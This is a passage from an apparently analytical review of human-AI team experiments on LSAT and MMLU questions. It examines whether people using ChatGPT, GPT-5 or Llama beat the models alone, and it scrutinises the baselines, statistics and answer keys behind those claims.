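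In an earlier reanalysis, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) also found that people were selective about when they followed the AI, but not nearly selective enough. They compared the LSAT teams with an ideal decision-maker who sees both the AI's answer and a person's, and picks whichever is more likely to be right. They divided the teams' shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong items. For example, if a person disagrees with the AI on ten items and would do best to follow it on a particular six, following it on nine causes reliance loss, and following it on a different six causes discrimination loss.

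People followed the AI somewhat more often than was ideal, but Guo and colleagues found that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss, and explanations did not significantly reduce either that or the reliance loss. A general warning to trust the AI less would probably not have helped much, because people needed a way to tell which of its answers to doubt. The method has to take the human answers from people who worked without the AI, so the split between the two losses is an estimate. However, the reliance loss was so small that a moderate error in it would not change the conclusion.

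Participants also differed in ways the averages don't show. Riedl and Weidmann fitted a model that separates a person's judgement, meaning the average of their accuracy on items the AI got right and on items it got wrong, from their deference, meaning how much better they did when the AI was right. On the LSAT task, people varied almost as much in deference as in judgement. If two people had the same judgement, but one was a standard deviation more deferential than average and the other a standard deviation less, a rough calculation from these results suggests that the more deferential person would score about 69 per cent with this AI and the other about 67. If the AI had been right 95 per cent of the time and neither had changed their habits, they would have scored about 88 and 69 per cent. A person's score with an AI therefore depends partly on the AI, so it would be hard to use this experiment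 to identify people who are good at working with AI in general.

### Would it hold with other problems?

Bansal and colleagues showed that teams beat the AI on these 20 items. Generalizing that result to other LSAT problems with a statistical test that allows only for variation among people is a version of what the psychologist Herbert Clark called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) describes the fallacy as assuming that certain details of an experiment don't matter when they do. Here the detail is which 20 items the experimenters happened to choose.

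The teams' lead over the AI was about 0.9 of an item. People corrected 44 per cent of the AI's seven errors, so each error added an average of 0.44 of an item to the teams' score. If nobody had caught two of the seven, the lead would have disappeared. Some LSAT items have a wrong option that attracts nearly everyone, and a different set of items from the preparation book could easily have included two of them.

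To measure this uncertainty, Riedl and Weidmann estimated how hard each item was for people with and without the AI. They then gave the items random weights, calculated the weighted accuracy of people and teams, and repeated this many times. Some repetitions gave more weight to errors that people caught easily, and others to errors that most people missed. The resulting interval for the lead, from −2.1 to 9.9 points, allows for a sizeable win, a tie or a small loss.

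They conclude that the LSAT win does not generalise beyond these items. That wording could mislead, because the analysis's best estimate is still that teams would beat the AI by about four points on other problems. It shows only that 20 items are too few to be confident of this. The interval may also be too narrow, because the weighting always kept the AI's accuracy at 65 per cent and so left out the possibility that the AI would do better or worse on a new set. Fixing the accuracy is reasonable if the question is about other sets of problems on which the AI scores 65 per cent, since the experimenters chose items to match its accuracy to people's.

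On the two review tasks, which had 50 items each, teams still beat the AI under the same analysis, by 3.6 points on book reviews and 4.8 on beer reviews. Both intervals excluded zero. Wrong advice also still lowered people's accuracy on all three tasks. On LSAT items that the AI gets wrong, the estimated loss was 14.1 points, and its interval also excluded zero. For the LSAT, the data are therefore stronger evidence that wrong recommendations lower people's accuracy than that teams beat the AI alone.

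The original claim accurately describes what happened. About 400 people worked with the AI, and on average they scored higher than it did on the same items. The AI's answers were fixed in advance, so a lucky or unlucky run cannot explain the difference. The experiment shows that a team can beat its stronger member on logical reasoning problems even when the AI offers only an answer and a number. It cannot establish whether teams would usually do so with an AI of this kind.

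### A smaller experiment with the same explanations

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes an experiment that reused the expert explanations from 2021 but took the recommendations from ChatGPT-5. The 80 participants were university students with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and each answered ten fairly hard LSAT questions. The experimenters chose the questions so that ChatGPT-5 was right on six of them, and they showed everyone its recorded answers. As in 2021, participants could not chat with the AI.

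| What people saw with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Agreement with the AI's right answers | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| The expert explanations from 2021 | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanations by ChatGPT-5 | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Only the group that saw ChatGPT-5's own explanations beat its solo score of 60 per cent. The group that saw probabilities, which most resembled the confidence-only condition of 2021, scored 13 points below the AI. The probabilities may have been a poor guide, since ChatGPT-5 often gave very high ones to wrong answers. The group that saw experts' explanations did not beat the AI either.

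ChatGPT-5's explanations led people to agree more often with its right answers and also to correct more of its wrong ones, whereas in 2021 explanations of the recommended option had increased agreement with right answers but reduced correction of wrong ones. One possible reason is that the prompt asked ChatGPT-5 for a short comment on each of the four options, which may have helped people to compare them. If so, explanations may have failed in 2021 more because they were two-sentence arguments for a chosen answer than because explanations in general don't help. But each group had only 20 people, and each correction rate is based on four items. No group worked without the AI, so the experiment cannot show whether the best group, which beat ChatGPT-5, also did better than unaided people would have.

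## Two studies in which people with ChatGPT scored slightly below ChatGPT alone

Fernandes and colleagues let people talk to a chatbot, whereas participants in the 2021 experiment could not ask the AI questions. The chatbot was also slightly more accurate than the 2021 AI. In two studies, people with ChatGPT solved between three and four more problems out of 20 than people without it, but on average they scored slightly lower than ChatGPT alone.

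The studies mainly tested whether people can judge how well they did with an AI's help (on average they guessed too high), so the January 2025 preprint covers ChatGPT's solo score only briefly. The exact scores come from this preprint. *Computers in Human Behavior* published the article on 27 October 2025, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes the published article and gives the same numbers of participants, a gain of about three points from using ChatGPT, and a higher average for ChatGPT alone.

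### How the studies worked

For Study 1, Fernandes and colleagues recruited 274 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They excluded 28, mostly for failing an attention check or finishing too quickly, which left 246. About two thirds had at least a bachelor's degree. Thirteen had taken the LSAT before, but they did no better than the rest.

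Each participant solved 20 LSAT problems in random order, with the problem on the left of the screen and a GPT-4o chat window on the right. For every problem, they had to send at least one message, wait for the reply, choose an answer and rate their confidence in it. They could chat for as long as they liked, though most relied heavily on the first reply.

Study 1 had no unaided group, so the experimenters used the one from *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021), in which 3,543 people were given the same problems in June 2019.

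In Study 2, Fernandes and colleagues gave the same 20 problems to 500 new participants, half with ChatGPT and half without. They also promised a bonus to people who guessed their own score accurately, but eventually paid everyone the full 50 pence. They kept 245 people in the ChatGPT group but only 207 in the other. Most of those they excluded had finished too quickly, which is harder to do when every problem requires a wait for the chatbot. The unaided group therefore lost more careless participants, which probably raised its average and made the benefit of ChatGPT look slightly smaller than it was.

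The experimenters ran GPT-4o alone on the 20 problems 100 times. It averaged 13.65 right answers, or 68 per cent, which they used as the baseline in both studies.

### The scores

| Average score out of 20 | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 13.65 | 13.65 |
| People with ChatGPT | 12.98 | 13.31 |
| People without ChatGPT | 9.45 | 9.71 |
| Lead of people with ChatGPT over people without | 3.53 | 3.60 |
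| Lead of people with ChatGPT over ChatGPT alone | −0.67 | −0.34 |

In both studies, people with ChatGPT outscored unaided people by about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. The preprint reports an average of 9.71 for the unaided group in Study 2, but it also reports averages of 9.50 for those who had taken the LSAT and 9.52 for those who had not, which cannot combine to make that average. The difference of 0.2 points hardly matters next to a gain of 3.6.

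People using ChatGPT scored lower on average than ChatGPT alone, by two thirds of an item (0.23 standard deviations) in Study 1 and one third of an item (0.14 standard deviations) in Study 2. Unaided people scored about four items below ChatGPT, and using it closed 84 per cent of that gap in Study 1 and 91 per cent in Study 2.

The average scores don't show how often people corrected ChatGPT's errors or replaced its right answers with wrong ones, because the shortfall is only the difference between the two. To finish 0.67 items behind in Study 1, people must have replaced about 5 per cent of ChatGPT's right answers with wrong ones if they corrected none of its errors, or about 14 per cent if they corrected 20 per cent of its errors.

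Dolan attributes the lower team score to people sometimes accepting ChatGPT's bad advice and sometimes overriding its good advice. But accepting bad advice cannot explain why they scored below ChatGPT, because someone who accepted every answer would, on average, have tied with it. They must have lost marks by rejecting right answers, or by writing prompts that led ChatGPT to give worse answers than it gave alone.

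A likely reason these teams lost when those in the 2021 experiment won is that the people and the AI were less evenly matched. Unaided people scored about 20 percentage points below GPT-4o here, but about seven points below the AI in 2021. The 2021 experiment also paid people for right answers. The AI's accuracy does not explain the different results. To beat an AI that gets 68 per cent right, a team has to correct wrong answers at more than 2.15 times the rate at which it spoils right ones, compared with 1.9 times in 2021. The 2021 teams managed 2.6 times, and at the same rates of correcting and spoiling they would have beaten GPT-4o by nearly half an item.

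### How certain is the shortfall?

Fernandes and colleagues compared the participants' scores with ChatGPT's average of 13.65 using a one-sample t-test, which allows for variation among people but treats ChatGPT's average as exact. The shortfall was statistically significant in both studies (p < 0.001 in Study 1 and p = 0.031 in Study 2).

The preprint doesn't report how much the 100 solo runs varied, but it is possible to work out limits. Scores are whole numbers, so runs that average 13.65 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.48. For the upper limit, let *p* be ChatGPT's chance of solving a given problem. If it answers each problem independently, the variance of its total score is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the 20 problems. With an average of 13.65, this sum is largest when every problem has the same *p* of 0.6825, which gives

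√(20 × 0.6825 × 0.3175) ≈ 2.08

The standard deviation of the runs is therefore between about 0.5 and 2.1 marks, so the standard error of an average over 100 runs is between about 0.05 and 0.21 marks.

Study 1's shortfall remains significant even at the upper limit, with p at about 0.02. Study 2's result is less certain, because its p-value could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.19. It exceeds 0.05 if the standard deviation of the runs was more than about three quarters of a mark. Across both studies, the 491 people who used ChatGPT averaged half an item less than ChatGPT alone, and that difference would be significant at either limit. It is fairly safe to conclude that they did slightly worse than ChatGPT alone on these problems. Even the widest interval for Study 2 includes a lead of at most about a fifth of an item for people using ChatGPT.

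The statistical test also treats the 20 problems as fixed, and Study 2 used the same ones. Very few problems could account for the shortfall. In Study 1, a single problem that ChatGPT always solved and two thirds of participants got wrong would account for all of it.

Both studies also compared their participants with the same solo runs of GPT-4o. If the prompt in those runs suited GPT-4o better than the prompts people typically wrote, for example, it would have put both groups at the same disadvantage.

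### Did most people beat ChatGPT?

Fernandes and colleagues report that 55 per cent of the participants in Study 1 (136 of 246) and 59 per cent of the ChatGPT group in Study 2 (145 of 245) performed better than ChatGPT. They describe the Study 1 result as synergy for slightly more than half of the participants. Readers can check this claim against the distribution of scores in that study.

| Score in Study 1 | Number of people |
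|---|---|
| 13 or lower | 110 |
| 14 | 59 |
| 15 | 55 |
| 16 | 22 |
| 17 or higher | 0 |

The 136 people who "performed better" are those who scored 14 or more, and many of ChatGPT's own runs must have done the same. If the runs' scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one mark, about 56 per cent of runs would have scored 14 or more, compared with about 53 per cent for a standard deviation of two marks and about 60 per cent for 0.6. The participants' figures of 55 and 59 per cent are in the same range. Some participants may well have improved on ChatGPT's answers, but these percentages are not evidence that they did.

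By the same standard, 30 of the 207 unaided people in Study 2 also beat ChatGPT. Nobody in the ChatGPT group took the test without it, so there is no way to tell which of them could have beaten ChatGPT unaided.

In Study 1, a minority of low scorers pulled the average below ChatGPT's. The 110 people who scored below 14 averaged 10.8, nearly three points below ChatGPT's mean, while the rest averaged 14.7, about one point above it. The median score was 14, so the typical participant did about as well as ChatGPT.

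Some people evidently scored a good deal lower than they would have by copying ChatGPT's answers, so chance variation in its replies does not fully explain those low scores. If everyone had copied, their scores would have varied no more than ChatGPT's own, with a standard deviation of at most 2.1. The actual standard deviations were 2.9 in Study 1 and 2.4 in Study 2.

### Why nobody scored above 16 in Study 1

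Fernandes and colleagues divided participants into quartiles by score, but so many people had the same score that the groups were very uneven. The top "quartile" in Study 1 had just 22 people, all of whom scored 16, the highest score anyone got.

This is unlikely to be chance. If every participant had had a 65 per cent chance of solving each problem, about 11 of the 246 would have scored 17 or more by luck, and differences in ability would have raised that number. The most likely explanation is that almost everyone who used ChatGPT got the same four or so problems wrong.

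GPT-4o may have given the same wrong answers to those problems nearly every time, and people may have accepted them. This is plausible because Ku found that larger models usually repeat their mistakes. ChatGPT averaged 6.35 errors per run. If people almost never corrected four of them, they could gain marks only on the other two or three, but could lose marks on any of the nearly 14 problems ChatGPT got right.

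Alternatively, the four problems may have been too hard for people with or without ChatGPT. The unaided scores offer some evidence against this. A bell curve with the mean and standard deviation that Jansen and colleagues report would put about 90 of their 3,543 participants at 17 or above. The same kind of curve correctly predicts that 14.5 per cent of the unaided group in Study 2 would score 14 or more. The figure of 90 is still an estimate, and Jansen and colleagues mention only that relatively few people had extreme scores. But if it is roughly right, about six of the 246 people in Study 1 could have scored above 16 without ChatGPT, and its wrong answers may have lowered the strongest participants' scores.

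Another possibility is that the answer key is wrong for some problems, so that ChatGPT and its users lost marks for correct answers. Fernandes and colleagues got the problems from Jansen and colleagues, who had used the closest version they could obtain from the researchers who first assembled the test in the 1990s. The preprint doesn't report results for individual problems or a check of the key. Recent models make very few errors on the LSAT, so they could be used to check the key quickly. If several of them agreed on an answer that the key marks as wrong, the key would be suspect.

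The ceiling also affects how much better the teams could have done. In 2021, unaided people did about as well on the items the AI got wrong as on the rest. If that were true here, oracle selection would average

13.65 + 6.35 × 0.47 ≈ 16.6

An average ideal team would then have scored higher than the best real participant in Study 1. But if people and ChatGPT failed the same four problems, the ideal score would be lower, and the real teams would have fallen short of it by less. Both research teams have put data in public repositories, and comparing the answers problem by problem would show which case is closer to the truth.

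### The people who worked without ChatGPT

Jansen and colleagues were studying the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who do badly at a task to overrate their performance most. David Dunning and Justin Kruger described it in 1999, using a 20-problem logical reasoning test among other tasks. Jansen and colleagues wanted to repeat that experiment with far more people. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk $3 each, who took 23 minutes on average. Each problem had five options, so guessing would average 4 correct answers, and the workers averaged 9.45.

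Fernandes and colleagues call this a representative sample, but the reporting form that accompanies the 2021 article describes it as "Not representative". Jansen and colleagues argue only that such workers represent the population far better than the undergraduates in earlier studies did. The choice matters because the undergraduates in the 1999 experiment averaged 12.9 without any help, almost exactly what the participants in Study 1 averaged with ChatGPT. GPT-4o would have been only slightly better at the test than undergraduates like these. They might have gained less from using it and been better at catching its mistakes, so neither study can show how well they would have done with its help.

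Online workers typically seem to get just under half the problems right unaided. *Modeling the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2018) reports an earlier experiment in which 226 online workers averaged 9.39 on a different set of 20 problems, from the 2007 LSAT. The unaided group in Study 2 came from another website five years after the 2019 data, but its average was only about a quarter of a point above the 2019 average of 9.45.

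That similarity also suggests that not many people in the unaided group secretly used a chatbot, which nobody could have done in 2019. If many had, their average would probably have been well above 9.45.

### Forced prompts, old questions and pay

Fernandes and colleagues point out that people normally decide for themselves whether to consult a chatbot, and may ignore it or go back to it several times. Their participants had to consult it on every problem. Someone who had already worked out the right answer still had to read ChatGPT's reply, which may have led them to change it. But participants also had to consult ChatGPT on problems they would have got wrong alone, and since it was right far more often than they were, the requirement probably raised the average score. The studies therefore measure how people do when they always ask, and someone good at choosing when to ask might do better.

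The problems may also have been in GPT-4o's training data. According to Jansen and colleagues, the 1999 test drew on the LSAT from 1993, so the questions were about 30 years old when OpenAI trained the model. Fernandes and colleagues argue that their findings should still apply to other tasks because GPT-4o's score was far from perfect. This is only partly reassuring, since a model can get a question wrong even if it was trained on it. Any advantage from training on the questions would have raised ChatGPT's score alone, but it would also have improved the answers that participants received. It is therefore a bigger problem for measuring how much people gained from using ChatGPT than for comparing the teams with ChatGPT alone.

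Neither study paid people for getting answers right. Participants in Study 1 earned a fixed hourly rate, and those in Study 2 could earn a bonus for accurately guessing their own score, whatever it was. Someone who copied every reply could therefore earn as much as someone who checked each one. The ChatGPT group in Study 2 scored a third of a point higher than the participants in Study 1, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.17). It is unclear whether people would have corrected more of ChatGPT's errors if they had been paid to do so.

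The ChatGPT group in Study 2 also took longer, spending an average of 52 minutes on the study compared with 25 for the unaided group. Some of the extra time went to a questionnaire about knowledge of AI that only the ChatGPT group filled in, and some to writing a prompt and waiting for a reply 20 times.

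## A 2026 study in which people beat a model on problems chosen so that it failed half of them

In May 2026 Fernandes and colleagues released a follow-up experiment in which 559 people worked on ten LSAT-style problems with newer models. This time people scored higher than the AI. Those who used GPT-5 averaged a little over six right answers, and GPT-5 alone got five.

This result is weaker evidence of synergy than it first appears. The experimenters chose the problems so that the AI would fail half of them, but it may have answered more than half correctly when participants used it. The study also had no participants work on the problems without AI.

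### Three ways of showing the AI's reasoning

The experiment mainly tested whether seeing a model's reasoning trace, the step-by-step text it writes before its final answer, helps people to solve problems and to judge how well they did. Fernandes and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, recruited 570 people in the United States through Prolific, and excluded 11. Each participant used one of three displays:

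- **Answer only.** 187 people used GPT-5 and saw its answer without any reasoning trace.
- **Summary.** 189 people used GPT-5 and saw a short summary of its reasoning together with the answer.
- **Full trace.** 183 people used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download. They saw its whole reasoning trace first and could then press a button to see its answer.

The full-trace group needed a different model because GPT-5 gives users only summaries of its reasoning.

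As in the earlier studies, each problem appeared beside a chat window, and participants had to send at least one message per problem. One problem quoted Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common and asked which of five statements was most nearly parallel to it. The best choice is presumably that jumbo shrimp may not actually be very big, since there too the thing may lack the quality in its name.

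Participants earned £8 an hour. The experimenters offered them another 40 pence for correctly guessing their own score, but eventually paid it to everyone. Again, participants earned nothing extra for getting the problems right.

### The scores

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Model's score alone, out of 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| People's average score | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
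| Standard deviation | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.21 |
| Lead over the model | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.46 |

All three groups scored significantly above 5 (p < 0.001 for each). The full-trace group scored significantly below the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Excluding participants made little difference. Fernandes and colleagues reported averages of 6.19, 6.08 and 5.45 in an earlier workshop paper that kept ten more participants.

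The paper's discussion of the full-trace group does not match its test results. According to the discussion, this group performed at the level of the model alone, and the trace pulled people towards that level. But the 95 per cent interval for the group's average runs from about 5.3 to 5.6, so these people also beat the paper's baseline of 5 for the model, though by less than half an item. The discussion would be right only if gpt-oss-20b scores higher than 5 on these problems. That is possible, but it would also put the baseline for the GPT-5 groups in doubt.

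### Did seeing the reasoning help?

The answer-only and summary groups are the best ones to compare, because both used GPT-5. The summary group scored slightly lower, by a difference of −0.07 items (95 per cent interval about −0.37 to 0.23), although Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that any kind of trace would raise scores. The interval makes a benefit of more than a quarter of an item unlikely. The summary group took 59 minutes on average and the answer-only group took 43, but some of the extra time went on three additional ratings and a comment box for each problem.

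Experiments on other tasks have had similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income exceeded a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw an explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations made people follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not significantly change their accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 students answered 37 per cent of visual puzzles correctly on their own, 50 per cent after seeing an AI's answer, and 49 per cent after seeing its explanation.

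In the same paper's LSAT experiment, by contrast, people who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations scored 24 points higher than those who saw only its answers. Those explanations covered every option, which may be more useful for checking an answer than a summary of how the model reached it. It is also unclear whether the answers in the answer-only display came with any justification. Fernandes and colleagues liken that display to early chatbots, which often gave some justification with an answer, and if GPT-5 did the same, a summary would have had less to add. The experiment with ChatGPT-5 was small, but it is a reason not to conclude that explanations never help on LSAT problems.

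The full-trace result is harder to interpret. These participants scored 0.72 items lower than the answer-only group, but they used a different model as well as a different display, and they had to press a button to see the answer. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge both problems and argue that the button should have encouraged people to think for themselves, so the harm from full traces may be greater than it looks. This is a reasonable argument about the button, but it doesn't address the difference between the models.

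Two models with the same score on ten problems can still be very different to work with. One may give more convincing arguments for its wrong answers, or change its answers more readily when a participant objects. A model's score may also change with its settings. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-20b scores 57 per cent on a set of hard science questions at its lowest level of reasoning effort and 72 per cent at its highest, and 37 and 92 per cent on a 2025 mathematics competition. Fernandes and colleagues do not report which level they used, so it is hard to know whether they used the same one for the screening and for participants.

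Some evidence also suggests that visible reasoning steps can help people find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logical problems in six formats, and inserted a single mistake into some solutions. People preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding the mistakes in plain step-by-step reasoning. These solutions averaged only about four steps, whereas some participants in the full-trace group complained about how much they had to read. Lim and colleagues also asked people specifically to look for mistakes. The low full-trace score may therefore come from long, unedited traces, gpt-oss-20b, or both.

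### How did GPT-5 fail half the problems?

GPT-5 got 99.1 per cent of Ku's 633 older LSAT logical reasoning items right, so one would have to search roughly 500 items to find five that it fails. With its reasoning switched off, it got 95.3 per cent right, and about 100 items would be enough. Fernandes and colleagues say they screened items so that the two models performed equally well, and deliberately included some on which the models' shared answer was wrong. They do not say how many items they screened, where the items came from, or how many times they ran each model. These details matter because GPT-5 could have failed the five items for several reasons.

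The model may have been unlucky on some of the problems it failed. When Ku gave GPT-5 the full set of 1,037 questions, which also includes reading comprehension, it got about 28 wrong on its first attempt. On 18 of those, its most common answer over five attempts was right. Larger models usually repeat their answers, but most of these first-attempt errors were evidently not GPT-5's usual answers. On the newer official test, GPT-5 made two first-attempt errors and its most common answer was wrong for both, but two errors are much less evidence.

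Participants were messaging a live model, so they may not have got the answers the experimenters saw during screening. If GPT-5 solved each of the five failed problems 24 per cent of the time and still solved the other five, people could have averaged 6.18 just by copying it. At 20 per cent, its true score would be 6, and the answer-only group's lead would no longer be statistically significant. If the experimenters ran GPT-5 only once, and its failures were like those in Ku's larger set, it would probably have scored around seven with participants, which is better than they did.

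That estimate is probably too high, because the experimenters also required gpt-oss-20b to do no better. A problem that two models fail is more likely to be one GPT-5 always fails. The experimenters may also have run each model repeatedly. Because those details are missing, GPT-5's real score on these problems could plausibly be from five to seven.

Luck could also explain some of the gap between the full-trace group and the others. GPT-5 fails so few problems that any one failure is more likely to be a fluke than a weaker model's failure would be. Its score may therefore have risen more than gpt-oss-20b's between the screening and the experiment. If so, the full-trace group was working with a less accurate model, even though both models had scored 5.

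As in the 2025 studies, some answer keys may be wrong. The Law School Admission Council reviews official LSAT questions carefully, but "LSAT-style" problems from other sources may have had less scrutiny, and choosing problems that strong models fail tends to select those with faulty keys. On those problems, participants who chose the keyed answer would get credit for correcting GPT-5 when GPT-5 was right.

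### How much did people add?

Suppose that the keys are correct and that GPT-5 gave participants the same five wrong answers as in the screening. With five right and five wrong answers, the team's lead in items is

5*c* − 5*s* = 1.18

where *c* is the correction rate and *s* the spoiling rate. The correction rate was therefore about 24 percentage points higher than the spoiling rate. If people spoiled none of GPT-5's right answers, they corrected 24 per cent of its wrong ones. If they spoiled 10 per cent, they corrected 34 per cent.

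The lower figure is close to what guessing would achieve. Someone who picks one of five options at random is right 20 per cent of the time, or 25 per cent after ruling out the AI's wrong answer. Guessing on only the five failed problems would add between 1 and 1.25 items.

On problems selected in this way, people could beat the AI without being able to solve anything that it could not, and without knowing which five it had failed. Guessing on all ten would have lost them far more points on the five that GPT-5 solved than it gained them on the other five. But if the five it solved were easy, most people would have agreed with its answers instead of guessing. If the five it failed were very hard or ambiguous, people's own answers would have been scattered across the options, and some would have matched the key by luck.

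However, this explanation requires people to have spoiled almost none of GPT-5's right answers, which would be unusual. Participants in the 2021 experiment spoiled about 17 per cent of the AI's right answers, and those in the first of the 2025 studies spoiled at least 5 per cent. If people here also spoiled 17 per cent, they corrected about 41 per cent of GPT-5's errors, which is well above chance. At the 2021 experiment's rates of correction and spoiling, people would have beaten GPT-5 by about 1.4 items on these ten problems, close to the actual 1.18.

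The spread of scores is also hard to explain by copying alone. If everyone had copied GPT-5, and it had solved the five failed problems 24 per cent of the time and the others every time, the standard deviation would have been at most

√(5 × 0.236 × 0.764) ≈ 0.95

The actual figure was 1.46. Copying could produce that much variation only if GPT-5 had also failed nearly a quarter of the problems it had solved in the screening, which is unlikely for such a strong model. Many participants must therefore have rejected some of its answers, or written prompts that changed them. So their choices affected their scores, though they may not have helped on average. One person in the answer-only group got all ten problems right.

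Experiments with recorded AI answers give some reason for doubt. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave about 400 people two difficult LSAT questions each. People answered alone, then saw advice the experimenters had prepared with GPT-4o, and answered again. The experimenters randomly chose right or wrong advice for each question, so the AI was right half the time, as in the 2026 experiment. People's accuracy rose from 36.0 to 46.1 per cent, still about four points below the AI's.

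This design avoids most of the problems with the 2026 result. The AI's answers could not improve between the screening and the experiment, its errors did not depend on which questions were hard for it, and every participant answered without help first. But people's unaided accuracy was not far above the 20 per cent expected from guessing, so the questions were probably harder for them, which left them less able to recognise bad advice.

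In the experiment described above, the students who saw only ChatGPT-5's recorded answers also scored lower than it did, by 11.5 points. They had more reason to try than the 2026 participants, because they earned ten shekels for each right answer. In the 2026 experiment, where GPT-5 answered live, the answer-only group beat its recorded score by 11.8 points. This difference would be expected if GPT-5 did better with participants than in the screening. But the experiments differed in other ways too, and the students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations beat its recorded answers, so the comparison is at most suggestive.

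### What is missing

Even if people really did beat GPT-5, strict synergy also requires them to beat their own unaided score. That score matters more than usual when the problems were chosen for the model's failures. If people would have averaged more than 6.18 alone, using GPT-5 lowered their scores. This seems unlikely, since unaided online workers averaged between 47 and 58 per cent in the main 2021 and 2025 experiments, but none of them worked on this set. Fernandes and colleagues treat the results as closer to augmentation than to synergy, but without an unaided group the experiment cannot show augmentation either.

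The experimenters already have the most useful of the missing data, because their software stored every chat. Comparing GPT-5's reply on each problem with the participant's final answer would show how often GPT-5 was right during the experiment, how many of its errors people corrected, and how many of its right answers they changed to wrong ones. Running both models 100 times on the ten problems, as the 2025 studies did with GPT-4o on their 20, would give a proper baseline for the models alone, provided the settings were the same as for participants. Measuring how well people do without AI would require a new group of participants, and an LSAT expert should check the answer keys for the five problems that GPT-5 failed.

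## An experiment with open conversation on mathematics, physics and moral questions

The strongest evidence that people working with a chatbot can beat the chatbot alone comes from mathematics, physics and moral questions, not LSAT problems. Riedl and Weidmann analysed data on 667 people who answered such questions, first alone and then in open conversation with one of two language models. They report that people working with GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4o alone, and that people improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself. Most experiments have found no such advantage. On average, the teams in *AutoAnalysis* scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better partner.

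However, the claim about GPT-4o depends on how the model had to answer when it worked alone. People working with it averaged 78 per cent. Alone, it scored 71 per cent when it could reply only with a letter, but about 87 per cent when it could write out its reasoning, as it could in the conversations. The evidence of synergy is better for the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, and for questions that both the person and the AI would probably get wrong alone.

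### How the experiment worked

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 four-option questions from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions that developers use to test language models. Of these, 228 were mathematics questions at three levels, 84 were physics questions and 84 were moral questions, which ask whether the main character in each of two short scenarios does something clearly wrong. Another research team had already checked the questions for errors, and Chang and colleagues rechecked those that OpenAI's o1 model got wrong. Faulty answer keys are therefore less of a worry here than in the LSAT studies with ChatGPT.

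Chang and colleagues recruited 650 people through Prolific for the main study. Riedl and Weidmann's slightly higher number probably includes people who did not finish. Each participant got one subject and one model at random, and answered three questions alone and then nine with the chatbot. For those nine, some used the chatbot from the start, while others first answered each question alone.

Participants had to send between 1 and 20 messages per question. Chang and colleagues prevented them from copying and pasting the question into the chat, to discourage cheating and trivial conversations. They argued that people with a real question usually have it in their heads rather than in text they could paste.

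To get the solo scores, they ran each model 50 times on each question in three ways. In two, the model had to answer with a single letter, either after seeing five example questions or without any examples. In the third, which they call free text, they gave the model only the question and its options, then used GPT-4o to extract the final answer from the reply.

### Two baselines for the same model

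The table shows overall accuracy, calculated from Chang and colleagues' results for each subject. The letter-only scores are from the runs with examples.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 58% | 61% |
| AI alone, letter only | 71% | 39% |
| AI alone, free text | 87% | 64% |
| People who went straight to the AI | 78% | 69% |
| People who answered alone first | 78% | 73% |

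Riedl and Weidmann report scores of 55.5 per cent for unaided people, 71 per cent for GPT-4o alone and 39 per cent for Llama alone. The model scores match those from the letter-only runs. By these figures, people working with either model easily outscored both unaided people and that model alone.

The letter-only runs put the models at a disadvantage that they did not have in conversation. One question in the study asks for the probability that two marbles drawn from a bag of four red and six blue will be the same colour. A person or a language model can work this out in a few written lines, but a model that must reply with only a letter has to choose an option without writing any steps. On high-school mathematics, GPT-4o scored 49 per cent with letters only and 85 per cent with free text.

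Free text is the fairer baseline because participants received free-text replies. It also shows roughly what someone would score by pasting in every question and copying the answer. People with GPT-4o scored nearly nine points below this baseline. Chang and colleagues' standard errors, which treat the questions as a sample, suggest that this difference is uncertain by about two points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of baseline also affects how selective people must be about overriding the AI. To beat an AI that scores 71 per cent, they must correct its wrong answers at more than 2.4 times the rate at which they change its right answers to wrong ones. If the AI scores 87 per cent, the ratio must exceed 6.7.

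Chang and colleagues concluded that an AI's solo accuracy does not predict how well people will do with it, and they did not interpret their results as synergy with GPT-4o. On mathematics, people with GPT-4o scored significantly higher than people alone and significantly lower than GPT-4o alone. Across all questions, people with GPT-4o did worse than free-text GPT-4o on 57 per cent and better on 15 per cent. Part of that imbalance is unavoidable, since nobody can improve on a model that always gets a question right, but people with GPT-4o also scored lower on average.

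### The case for synergy with the weaker model

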